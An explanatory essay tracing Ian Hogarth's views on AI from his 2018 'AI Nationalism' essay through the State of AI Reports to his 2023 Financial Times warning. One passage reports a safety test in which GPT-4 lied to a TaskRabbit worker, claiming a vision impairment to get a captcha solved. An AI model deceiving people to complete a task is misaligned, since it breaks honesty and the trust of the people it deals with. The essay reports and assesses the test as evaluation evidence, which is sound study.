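# How Ian Hogarth's views on AI changed, 2018 to 2023

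## Who is Ian Hogarth, and what did he argue in "AI Nationalism" in 2018?

Ian Hogarth is a British entrepreneur and investor who has written about artificial intelligence for a general audience since 2018. In June of that year he published "AI Nationalism", an essay predicting that states would compete for control of the technology. In April 2023 he warned in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing towards AI that could destroy humanity, and in June 2023 he became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce.

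According to Hogarth's own biography, he studied engineering at Cambridge, specialising in machine learning, and in 2004 he built an early computer vision system that classified images of cancer biopsies. He then spent a year in Beijing learning Mandarin. In 2007 he and two friends founded Songkick, a service that helps music fans find concerts. Songkick later sued Ticketmaster for anticompetitive behaviour, and Ticketmaster paid $130 million to settle in January 2018. By then Hogarth had stepped back from running the company and was investing small sums, usually £5,000 to £10,000, in AI start-ups. Thornhill (2019), in *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, reported that he had backed about 40. The total later passed 50, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

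Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run such systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any intellectual task humans can, including producing new scientific knowledge. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hogarth wrote about AGI and compute in 2018, but not about alignment in this sense. He used the word "aligned" only about the interests of companies and states.

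### The argument of the essay

Hogarth's *AI Nationalism* began as a talk, which he gave to researchers, investors and politicians for nine months before publishing it on his website on 13 June 2018. His central prediction was that rapid progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics, in which states fund, protect and restrict AI to gain an advantage over one another. He called this AI nationalism.

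Hogarth gave three reasons why machine learning would unsettle relations between states. First, it would create enormous businesses and destroy millions of jobs, so the country that invested best might end up the strongest economically. Second, it would change warfare through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and a country that invested early and aggressively might gain military supremacy. Third, more general AI would eventually speed up science, which Hogarth thought might be the most destabilising effect. His example was a state whose lead in AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor. He compared machine learning with oil and nuclear technology, which also have civilian and military uses. Governments became involved in both fairly quickly and have remained involved.

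Hogarth then listed nine things a government can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine-learning research and academic institutions.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital, and so invest in the sector indirectly.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
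5. Become a key customer of domestic champions, the leading AI companies that have their headquarters in the country.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

He expected governments to make much more use of the later, stronger measures in the years that followed. He thought political leaders would start to ask whether they should block, or even reverse, purchases of important AI start-ups. France had already announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and in March Donald Trump had blocked the $117 billion takeover of Qualcomm, an American chip company. China had the most developed strategy, with an official goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and a large state fund for semiconductors, the area Hogarth considered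 its weakest.

Hogarth worried about countries that had no leading AI companies of their own. Seven companies dominated commercial AI, four of them American (Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu), and they paid even less tax abroad than at home. A country whose workers lost their jobs to imported AI might therefore lack the revenue to support them. Hogarth drew on Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once worked at Google China. Lee thought such a country would have to bargain with whichever power supplied most of its AI software, accepting welfare subsidies in return for letting that power's companies keep profiting from its people. Hogarth called this "a new kind of colonialism". He saw a small early example in Zimbabwe, which had agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a start-up in Guangzhou, in exchange for facial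 recognition technology.

Hogarth thought smaller countries had some chance of competing. The leading companies were spending hundreds of millions on compute, which Germany, Singapore or the UK could in theory match. He also guessed that only about 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of research. Britain and Canada would be in a strong position if those people mattered as much as a handful of physicists had to the atomic bomb, but the US and China would regain the advantage if progress instead required a large number of competent engineers.

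### DeepMind

Britain's strongest AI asset was DeepMind, a London laboratory that Hogarth called arguably the most important in the world. It was no longer effectively British, because the American company Google had bought it in 2014 for £400 million. By then, DeepMind's researchers had built a system that learned to play Atari games, but they had not yet made AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at Go.

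Hogarth did not blame anyone for the sale. He thought Google had made a brilliant purchase and had been an excellent parent company. He estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to carry out the same plans alone, which looked difficult in 2014 for a company without revenue. Still, he found it hard to believe that the sale had not left the UK worse off. He asked whether the government should, with hindsight, have blocked the deal, and whether there was a case, even then, for buying DeepMind out of Google and making it independent again.

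He put both as questions, and said little about how the second would work in practice. He wondered whether Google would want $5 billion or $50 billion for DeepMind, and doubted that Google would sell it to a rival like Amazon or Tencent at almost any price. He proposed no legal route. He was clearer about his goal, which went beyond British ownership. He believed that the UK *and the world* would be better off with an independent DeepMind, ideally one that eventually became a non-profit international organisation.

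Hogarth also saw little chance that British politicians would act. The Conservative MPs he spoke to kept bringing up British Leyland, the carmaker whose troubled history had put their party off state intervention. Labour's leaders were focused on nationalising railways, water and energy, and Brexit was absorbing everyone's attention. He argued that, as things stood, the government would do nothing when Google or Tencent made a multi-billion-dollar offer for the next promising British company.

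### What he already said about risk

Hogarth also argued that an arms race between states could shorten the time to AGI. Governments are slow to start but can then move very fast. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nobody in 1941 and over 100,000 people within three years. If states came to see AI in the same way, Hogarth thought, investment could grow to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level. He acknowledged that more money does not always lead to more progress, but thought it prudent to assume that it would here. He therefore argued that research on reducing the risks needed funding straight away.

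That last point takes up one sentence of a long essay. Hogarth did not say what the research should look like or how AGI might go wrong, and he did not write that AI might kill everyone. The dangers he described came from people using AI, and included states at war, terrorists and criminals with new cyberweapons, and countries reduced to dependence. He expected laboratories to stop publishing some of their work to keep it from malicious actors, and he feared that this secrecy would create a Cold War dynamic and favour the largest companies and states.

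He also treated AGI as a distant prospect and gave no date for it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had learned by playing only against itself and had beaten both AlphaGo and the best chess programs. Leading researchers told Hogarth they found this "uncanny". He thought AlphaZero might be another small step towards AGI, but he saw "a huge gulf" between the two.

### Prediction, approval and the global public good

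Hogarth separated what he expected from what he wanted, to keep readers from taking his argument as a call to join the race, and he called nationalism "a dangerous path". He borrowed George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism and nationalism. For Orwell, patriotism is defensive, a devotion to a place and a way of life that one has no wish to force on others, while nationalism always seeks more power and prestige for the nation. Hogarth thought a kind of "AI patriotism" would be good for smaller countries in the short term, so he wanted the UK to invest in its AI companies and protect them.

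In the long term, Hogarth wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS or the basic protocols of the internet. It would be looked after by a non-profit global organisation whose governance reflected the interests of all countries, which he described as a cross between Wikipedia and the UN. He praised OpenAI, then a non-profit, as a step in this direction. He also suggested that OpenAI and DeepMind might lead something like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He still held to the idea a year later, when he told Thornhill that he was working on "the Linux of AI", and in 2023 he returned to it in the form of a laboratory modelled on Cern.

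Hogarth thought stronger small countries would help the world move from rivalry over AI to treating it as a public good, because they would have a credible say in global questions. This argument is thin and fits poorly with the rest of his case. He had just explained that more state spending would probably speed AI up, yet he wanted one more state to spend. He once asked what would happen if the UK put about as much into AI as its £45 billion annual defence budget, instead of about £500 million over several years. By his own reasoning, that would have made the race faster. He promised to write more about international alternatives and conceded that moving directly to them was naive.

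### How the forecasts turned out

Hogarth was largely right about state intervention, and one case from 2026 fits his words almost exactly. In December 2025, Meta bought Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents and had moved its base from China to Singapore only that summer. Chinese regulators then ordered the companies to cancel the completed deal, and by June 2026 Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. The deal was worth $2 billion, and Beijing objected to it on national security grounds, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). A government had reversed the takeover of an AI start-up, which is what Hogarth had imagined Britain doing with DeepMind.

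States have also adopted export controls, which were not on Hogarth's list. The United States restricts China's access to the advanced chips needed to train the strongest models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through apps and websites or technology that is already public. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable. AsiaOne also reported that the two countries had set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI the month before, a modest start to the cooperation that Hogarth hoped would follow.

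He deserves some credit for foreseeing this, but France and the US had begun to restrict takeovers before he published. The UK, the country he most wanted to influence, mostly did not follow. Matt Davies, reviewing a decade of British policy for the AI Now Institute in 2024, found little attempt to block takeovers or to buy public stakes in important companies. The UK had 1.4 percent of the world's compute, which put it tenth, behind Italy, Russia and Finland.

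Hogarth's forecast about American antitrust law failed. He predicted that the government would not act against Google and Amazon, because "for now" Washington would care more about strengthening its position against China. He cited Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which made the same argument on Facebook's behalf. The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on 20 October 2020, 28 months after the essay, according to Orrick's *U.S. DOJ, State Attorneys General File Antitrust Complaint Against Google* (2020). The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon on 26 September 2023 (Confino and Hadero, 2023). In late 2026, Amazon and the Commission were still arguing over whether that trial should begin in March 2027, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

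Hogarth qualified his claim with "for now", which makes it partly defensible, more so for Amazon than for Google. But his reasoning proved wrong. One suit was filed under Trump and the other under Joe Biden, so rivalry with China did not protect the companies from either party.

### Reception

The first response came from the investor Matt Clifford, who called the essay superb and AI nationalism "the next big idea in geopolitics" in his weekly newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*. He was not an independent reviewer, since Hogarth had thanked him for comments on the text. Clifford singled out the prospect of "AI client states", countries that must attach themselves to an AI superpower. He disagreed mildly about Labour, believing its leadership was more interested in radical technology policy than Hogarth suggested. He also pointed out that the Baruch Plan had failed, which made it a discouraging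 model.

Spence (2019), in *The birth of AI nationalism*, judged that Hogarth's prediction did "not appear to be an exaggeration". Writing in the *New Statesman*, Spence used the prediction to support his argument that readers should worry about the political exploitation of AI and not be distracted by what he saw as fatalistic visions of robot dictators.

A more critical reading appears in Davies's chapter of *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), published by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI and the power of AI companies. Davies called the 2018 essay prescient, but he described the arms race as the "founding myth" of British AI policy. He argued that thinking in terms of a race assumes both that a state can change the speed of AI development but not its direction, and that whatever helps British companies will help the British public. He also thought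 Hogarth's question about DeepMind was misframed. American venture capital had paid for much of the company's early growth, and its ambitions followed the Silicon Valley model, so it was unclear whether there had ever been an independent DeepMind to save.

Hogarth had already conceded part of this. He noted that DeepMind's first investors came from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong. Turning the company into a non-profit, as he wanted, would also have changed its direction as well as its speed. Davies is more persuasive on the sale itself. DeepMind gave access to compute as one reason for joining Google, so a government that simply vetoed the deal would have kept the company in Britain without the resources that made it valuable. Hogarth's own figure of half a billion dollars supports this point.

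Kerry Mackereth (now McInerney), in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, took her definition of AI nationalism from Hogarth but objected to AI nationalism itself. She argued that talk of an arms race turns AI into a zero-sum contest, encourages unsafe development, and draws on an old Western fear of Asian people as a threat to civilisation. Her main evidence came from American official reports, such as one from a national commission which insisted that the US must win. Hogarth, by contrast, said that he meant "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech. He quoted the researcher Jeff Ding on how much American and Chinese companies gain from investing in each other, and wrote of his respect and affection for both countries, having lived in each. But he still used the language of a race, so he didn't answer her complaint that such language deepens suspicion between rivals.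 They agreed about the danger of haste, and Hogarth wanted risk research funded at once because a race would probably speed up AI development.

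## How did the State of AI Reports treat AI risk from 2018 to 2022?

Sixteen days after publishing "AI Nationalism", Hogarth released the first State of AI Report with Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist. The report is a long slide deck that surveys AI research, industry and politics each year and ends with predictions for the next 12 months. The five editions from 2018 to 2022 cover most of the time between Hogarth's essay and his warning in the *Financial Times*. They kept roughly the same layout, so it is easy to see when a new subject first appeared.

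The reports show what Hogarth was willing to put his name to, but they are a weaker guide to what he privately thought. He and Benaich presented them as joint work and had help from research assistants, contributors and reviewers, so a change of emphasis may have started with someone else.

### Geopolitics without AGI, 2018 to 2020

*State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018) had a section on politics, alongside those on research, talent, industry and predictions. Much of it was about jobs, wages and trials of basic income. Five slides headed "AI Nationalism" then covered the AI strategies of China, France, South Korea, the European Commission and the UK, and several more covered American efforts to stop China buying chip companies. Three of the eight predictions concerned conflict between states: that the government of a developed country would block an American or Chinese company from buying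 a leading machine-learning company, that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war, and that a major research institution would "go dark", holding back important work for geopolitical reasons.

Benaich and Hogarth wrote little about the danger of AI itself. They defined AI as a field that aims to match and then exceed the full range of human cognition, but they did not discuss what would happen if it succeeded. They raised safety in connection with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a computer vision system misread it, and gave the example of a system that could no longer detect pedestrians at a zebra crossing. One slide covered AI as a threat to humans, but it reported public opinion, from a Brookings survey of 1,535 American internet users.

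The next year, *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019) kept the politics section and added one on China, which covered Chinese research, factory automation and the country's dependence on imported chips. Benaich and Hogarth didn't take Chinese strength for granted. For example, they noted that owners had abandoned 91 percent of Chinese design patents within five years, so a large number of filings did not prove much commercial value. The report had no section on safety. They came closest to the subject when they predicted that governance would become a bigger topic as AI systems grew more powerful, and that at least one major AI company would substantially change its governance.

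Geopolitics still dominated in 2020. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) had 40 slides on politics, none of them about AGI or alignment. Nine covered facial recognition, including two wrongful arrests in Detroit, and others covered chips and military AI. In a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI system beat a human fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, using the same general approach DeepMind had used for Go. Hogarth and Benaich concluded that techniques from games could move quickly into weapons.

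Five more slides carried the "AI Nationalism" heading. One cited the forecast in Hogarth's essay that political leaders would start to question foreign takeovers, and presented new laws as evidence that this was happening. Germany had lowered the threshold for reviewing foreign stakes in AI companies from 25 to 10 percent, and Japan had begun inspecting stakes of 10 percent. The UK had given itself the power to examine mergers involving AI companies with revenues above £1 million, though the government seldom tried to block a deal.

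When Hogarth and Benaich used the term "AI safety" in 2020, they meant explainability, the study of why a model gives a particular answer. They also reported that larger models, datasets and computing budgets clearly improved performance, and that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had probably cost about $10 million to train. But their conclusions were mainly about expense. They warned of "outrageous" costs for ever smaller gains, and noted that many practitioners thought progress in mature areas had stalled. They already had some of the evidence on scale that would later worry Hogarth, but they did not yet treat it as a sign that AGI might be close.

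### 2021: safety enters through politics

The *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) put five slides on AI safety near the front of its politics section, followed by six on the governance of AI laboratories. It was the first report in the series to discuss at length whether the world was ready for AI much more capable than existing systems.

They started with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had tried to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She assumed that a model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative if researchers could train it. She then projected how quickly compute would get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, to estimate when someone would be able and willing to pay for the training. She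 put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2052 at about 50%.

The estimate depends heavily on the comparison with the brain. The date would be later if a model needs much more computation than a brain to do the same work, or if computation isn't the main obstacle, and earlier if less computation is enough. Hogarth and Benaich used the 2052 estimate to ask whether, if transformative AI might arrive within 30 years, enough people were working to make sure it went well. They did not adopt the date as their own prediction.

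Next they presented a survey by a team from Cornell, Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Sixty-eight percent thought AI safety should have a higher priority, up from 49 percent in a 2016 survey, and 73 percent opposed working on autonomous weapons. The survey defined safety broadly, as making sure that people deploy AI in ways that do not harm humanity. A researcher could therefore have wanted more of it because of biased algorithms or autonomous weapons, without expecting AGI at all. This makes the result poor evidence that most researchers shared the worry about transformative AI on the previous slide.

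Hogarth and Benaich's team did its own count and found fewer than 100 people working on long-term alignment at seven leading organisations. The count excluded work on nearer-term safety problems. DeepMind had the largest team, led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Anthropic had the highest share of its staff working on alignment, at 42 percent, followed by a group labelled HCAI, apparently Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at 36 percent. People who had left OpenAI had recently founded Anthropic, and Hogarth disclosed his stake in the company in the same slides.

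The report's opening summary has a different figure, fewer than 50 researchers working full-time on AI safety at the major AI labs. Hogarth and Benaich gave no explanation beside either number. The lower figure may cover only companies, while the seven organisations included academic groups, or the words "full-time" may have excluded some people. The difference between safety and alignment can't explain the gap, because they treated alignment as one part of safety, so the safety figure should have been the higher of the two. The field was tiny by either count, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine their point.

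They did see some reason for optimism in new alignment groups. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, had founded the Alignment Research Center, and Redwood Research had started with ten people.

In the governance slides, Hogarth and Benaich returned to some of Hogarth's older concerns. DeepMind had tried to negotiate a non-profit structure with Google, which had reportedly refused. Hogarth had wanted something similar for DeepMind in 2018, but he and Benaich now discussed it as a question of who should oversee AGI, not of British ownership. They also covered BigScience, a project partly inspired by the physics laboratory Cern, in which 600 researchers from 50 countries were building open language models.

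The politics section still had seven slides on military AI, and the summary included the claim that "AI is now literally an arms race". It was literal in the sense that armies were now using the technology. Israel had used a swarm of AI-guided drones in Gaza, thought to be the first use of a drone swarm in combat, and the US Air Force had let an AI system control the radar on a U-2 spy plane. The Pentagon had asked for $874 million for AI. These examples show that armies were adopting AI and spending more on it, but they are weaker evidence of a race, since only some of the official statements quoted on the slides described spending as a response to a rival.

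The next line of the summary was about the shortage of safety researchers. Benaich connected the two subjects in his launch note for the State of AI Report, writing that safety research lagged behind the commercial, civil and military deployment of AI. Hogarth had argued in 2018 that an arms race could bring AGI sooner. That argument would have linked the subjects more closely, but the safety slides did not use it.

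### 2022: a section of its own

The fifth edition, *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), came out on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was the first edition to give safety its own section, and safety replaced talent among the report's main subjects.

The 2021 glossary had included neither AGI nor AI safety. In 2022 Hogarth and Benaich also defined these terms. They described AGI as future machines that could match and then exceed human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks, and AI safety as a field that tries to reduce "the catastrophic risks which future AI could pose to humanity". This definition of AI safety is much narrower than the one in the 2021 survey, and has little to do with explainability or misread images of pedestrians.

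The new section took up fewer than 20 slides in a deck of more than 100. In the summary, safety got one point, while research and industry got five each and politics got four. The safety point said that safety research was gaining attention, talent and funding but remained far behind research on making AI more capable. The section also explained technical work, such as a New York University method for improving a model with people's written criticism instead of simple ratings. The researchers reported that 100 pieces of feedback were enough to bring GPT-3's summaries up to human level.

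Benaich and Hogarth estimated that 300 safety researchers now worked at large AI labs, and compared this with the figure of under 100 from the year before. Part of the increase may come from a difference in what they counted, because the earlier figure covered long-term alignment research at seven organisations, some of them academic.

One prediction concerned the governance of powerful AI labs. Another was that investors would put more than $100 million into dedicated alignment organisations within a year. Benaich and Hogarth expected this because more people would notice "the risk we are facing by letting AI capabilities run ahead of safety". Here they treated the danger as a fact rather than as a question for others to settle. This was six months before Hogarth's *Financial Times* article, and before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

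It is harder to say how much of the section was Hogarth's own work. Benaich thanked Nitarshan Rajkumar, a PhD student in AI at Cambridge, for help "particularly on AI Safety", so Rajkumar may be responsible for much of the added depth. Hogarth did promote the subject under his own name, in a tweet quoted in Slator's *State of AI Report Highlights*. He wrote that AI researchers increasingly saw safety as a serious concern, and cited a survey in which 69 percent wanted it to have a higher priority.

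Hogarth and Benaich continued to cover geopolitics. They described tensions over semiconductors as "sky high" and reported that defence start-ups were raising even more money.

### How they scored their predictions

Each year Hogarth and Benaich graded their previous predictions "yes", "no" or "sort of", with a line of evidence for each. They said they did this to keep themselves honest. It is a good habit, and readers can use the evidence to check the grades, but Hogarth and Benaich were still assessing their own predictions.

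Hogarth and Benaich made their best-known political prediction in 2020, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wanted to buy the British chip designer Arm. Arm licenses its designs to many competing companies. Hermann Hauser, who helped found Arm, argued that a sale would eliminate British jobs, end the company's neutrality and give the US government a say over who could use its technology. Hogarth and Benaich called the deal a major test of how governments would treat foreign takeovers, and predicted that Nvidia would not complete it. A year later the deal had missed its deadline and was under investigation, and in 2022 the companies formally cancelled it.

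The other seven predictions from 2020 had mixed results. As expected, DeepMind made a major advance in biology with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins. Two companies that use AI to discover drugs went public, and a type of model first built for language took the lead in image recognition. Microsoft showed that it could train models with more than 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, though it was unclear whether these models were any better. The prediction that a big company would close its AI lab was graded "sort of", because Alibaba's lab faded in a reorganisation. Facebook made no major advance in augmented reality, and Chinese and European defence start-ups did not raise $100 million in time.

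Hogarth and his co-author gave themselves four out of eight for their 2021 predictions. They were wrong about the market value of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, about mergers among AI chip companies, and about the spread of a Google programming tool. They also predicted that Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and become a "third pole" of AGI research, which they marked "not yet".

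Two of the four successes look generously marked, and a stricter marker would have given them two out of eight. One prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters. The model they cited had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53 percent, against the larger model's 90.88. Another prediction was about agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but the first evidence they cited was a DeepMind model that had not been trained that way.

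The 2022 report also revisited six older predictions under the heading "better late than never", and upgraded several. It counted the 2018 forecast of a blocked takeover as correct, saying that the UK and others had blocked the Arm deal. That overstates what happened, since the companies abandoned the purchase before Britain had reached a decision. The 2020 report had marked the 2019 prediction about company governance as a failure. The 2022 report changed this to a success because Anthropic had set itself up as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to serve a public purpose as well as its shareholders. But the prediction was that a major AI company would *change* its governance, and Anthropic had only just been founded.

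The $100 million forecast for alignment also depends on Anthropic, which had already raised $124 million by the time of the 2021 report. Another round of that size would fulfill the forecast. It is debatable whether such a round should count, because Anthropic also builds the powerful models that alignment researchers worry about, and by Hogarth and Benaich's figures more than half of its staff worked on something other than alignment.

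## What did he argue in April 2023, and what reasons did he give for his alarm?

On 13 April 2023, the *Financial Times* published Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He argued that a few companies were racing to build a technology that could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, that they did not know how to do this safely, and that governments should step in. He wrote that concerns raised by his work over several years had "solidified" into "deep fear".

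Hogarth used the name "God-like AI" for what others called AGI or superintelligence, because he thought a three-letter acronym failed to convey how much was at stake. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world around it. He said that nobody had built one yet and that it was very hard to predict when anyone would. The name stuck, but Omaar (2023), a policy analyst who discussed the essay in a statement to the US Senate, thought apocalyptic religious language got in the way of good-faith efforts to deal with the risks.

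The name also combines two ideas, the ability to do any task a human can do and the ability to transform the world. A system with the first ability does not necessarily have the second. Hogarth connected the two through self-improvement. People were still needed to improve AI, but he expected someone to eventually work out how to remove them from the process, after which the system could improve itself without limit. He gave this step only a few sentences at the end of the essay, although much of the danger he described depends on it.

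### The dinner in February

Hogarth began by describing a dinner at an AI researcher's home in London in February 2023. He asked one of the guests, who had made important contributions to the field, how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the guest replied. Hogarth asked whether the guest should be warning people. The guest was clearly struggling with the responsibility, but the speed of progress seemed to carry him along. Hogarth went home and thought about the world his four-year-old son might grow up in, and his shock turned to anger.

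The remark is weak evidence that AGI was close, because it was one unnamed person's opinion and something can be possible without being likely. Hogarth acknowledged that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more, and the forecast in his own 2021 report fell within that range. But the remark helps explain why his tone changed. In 2018 he had treated AGI as a distant prospect, and in 2023 a leading researcher would not rule out its arrival that year.

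In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he also said that spending time with the people building AI companies had shown him where the world was heading in ways that "just weren't really visible in any public setting". This had made him quite uncomfortable.

### Reasons that were new in 2023

Hogarth was also alarmed by a recent, sudden jump in ability between models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 percent on the American bar exam, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in the top 10 percent. Hogarth explained that engineers grow such systems rather than program them, and that ten times more data or compute can suddenly make a system behave very differently. Safety tests on one model might therefore be a poor guide to the safety of the next. The bar exam results probably make the jump look sharper than it was, because a percentile is a ranking, and when many candidates have similar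 marks, a moderate gain is enough to overtake most of them.

Another reason was that GPT-4 had deceived someone. During a safety test, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

ARC Evals, the testing team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, later described in *The TaskRabbit example* how much help the model had received. The team's prompt told the model to hire a person and gave it a TaskRabbit account. A researcher followed the model's commands to browse the web. When the model got stuck at one point, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve captchas. The team allowed such help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of existing models.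 The plan failed, apparently because the captcha had expired by the time the answer came back.

Still, GPT-4 came up with the lie without anyone suggesting it. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The test is good evidence that the model could produce a useful lie when a task called for one, but much weaker evidence that it could have carried out a deceptive plan without people to help it.

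Hogarth's third new reason was the huge amount of capital and talent that, he wrote, had moved into AGI research since the release of ChatGPT. In 2012 the only AGI start-up was DeepMind, which had $23 million in funding. By 2023 at least eight organisations had raised about $20 billion between them. In 2018 he had expected much larger investment to come from governments and bring AGI closer, but now private investors were providing it.

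Hogarth also wrote at length under his own name, for the first time, that AI might kill everyone. He used an example from a 2021 lecture by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The UN asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic, with by-products that are non-toxic and don't harm fish. The AGI invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and humanity slowly suffocates. The AGI has no wish to hurt anyone, but the UN's request did not tell it to preserve the oxygen.

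He backed this up with statements from the people building the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in 2023 that the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called AI the "number one risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. But Legg said that in 2011, so Hogarth could have used the warning in "AI Nationalism" in 2018 and did not.

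### Reasons he had held before

In April 2023 Hogarth cited the growth of compute as a reason for alarm, whereas in 2020 he and Benaich had worried mainly about its cost. He wrote that the compute used to train AI models had grown by a factor of one hundred million in ten years, or a little over sixfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of large models, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. Hogarth's rate is high by comparison, and the difference adds up over a decade, since fivefold annual growth would give a factor of about ten million. Either rate supports his point that the inputs were growing extraordinarily fast.

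He had also written about alignment before. In 2023 he called it essentially an unsolved problem and most of the progress cosmetic. For example, companies could train a model to refuse harmful questions, but determined users kept getting around the refusals, and nobody really understood what was happening inside the model. He repeated the 2021 count of alignment researchers, which put them at only about 2 percent of DeepMind's staff and 7 percent of OpenAI's. He did not use the higher but broader estimate from his own 2022 report, which would have made the shortage look less severe.

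He found it "deeply wrong" that a small group of private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. In 2018 he had already wanted an organisation representing all countries to look after AI, and the 2021 report had asked who should oversee the laboratories. He now thought the decisions might be about human survival, and that the companies might make them soon.

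### Why companies, and why not China?

In 2018 Hogarth had treated AI companies largely as assets that states would compete for. In April 2023 he focused on the companies themselves, because the leading ones explicitly aimed to build AGI. He had once discussed DeepMind's sale to Google as a British loss, but he now wrote that DeepMind had "fired the starting gun" on the race. OpenAI, which he had praised in 2018 when it was still a non-profit, became a for-profit company in 2019 and by 2023 was DeepMind's main rival.

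Hogarth thought the people running these laboratories had three motives for continuing despite the danger: they believed success would be enormously good for humanity, they had persuaded themselves that the result would be better if their own organisation was in control, and they wanted to be remembered for getting there first. The second motive keeps a race going even among people who would all prefer to slow down. Hogarth said many of the laboratories' leaders admitted in private that they had no way to coordinate, and he believed they would welcome government intervention. He also quoted Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who on 17 March had publicly asked whether it was wise to rush language models into the whole economy. Days later, OpenAI connected GPT-4 to many outside tools.

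Hogarth still discussed the role of states in the essay, and he expected China to use AI to strengthen its economy and army. American and European researchers often told him that they had to stay ahead because China might otherwise build AGI first. He thought China was unlikely to do so, for two reasons. The Chinese Communist Party has a long record of controlling companies in the name of stability, so it would probably not let one build a system that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping. And American sanctions were keeping the most advanced chips out of China.

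The argument about chips has held up fairly well. Chinese companies did reach the scale of GPT-4. The biggest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list of the largest known models, GLM-4-Plus, used an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in training, against 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But the American model Grok-3 used about 13 times as many as GLM-4-Plus. The gap in hardware was still large in November 2026, when a report summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

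The political argument is less convincing. It assumes that Chinese leaders would recognise a dangerous system in time and see it as a threat to their power. They might instead see it as a way to increase that power, and they could build one themselves. But Hogarth needed some answer to the question about China, because a slowdown in the West is much harder to defend if a rival is about to overtake it.

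### What he wanted done

Hogarth proposed two sets of rules, both borrowed from biology. Governments place very strict limits on "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and have sometimes halted it. They regulate new drugs less strictly, through clinical trials. Hogarth wanted governments to regulate attempts to build God-like AI the way they regulate gain-of-function research, and AI with a narrow, useful purpose the way they regulate new drugs.

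He illustrated the stricter rules with a thought experiment called "the Island". Researchers trying to build God-like AI would have to work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell the resulting systems only once they had been proved safe. Hogarth admitted that this sounded like *Jurassic Park*. His real-world model was Cern, which governments run together without a profit motive. He supported a practical plan to turn the AGI companies into a similar organisation.

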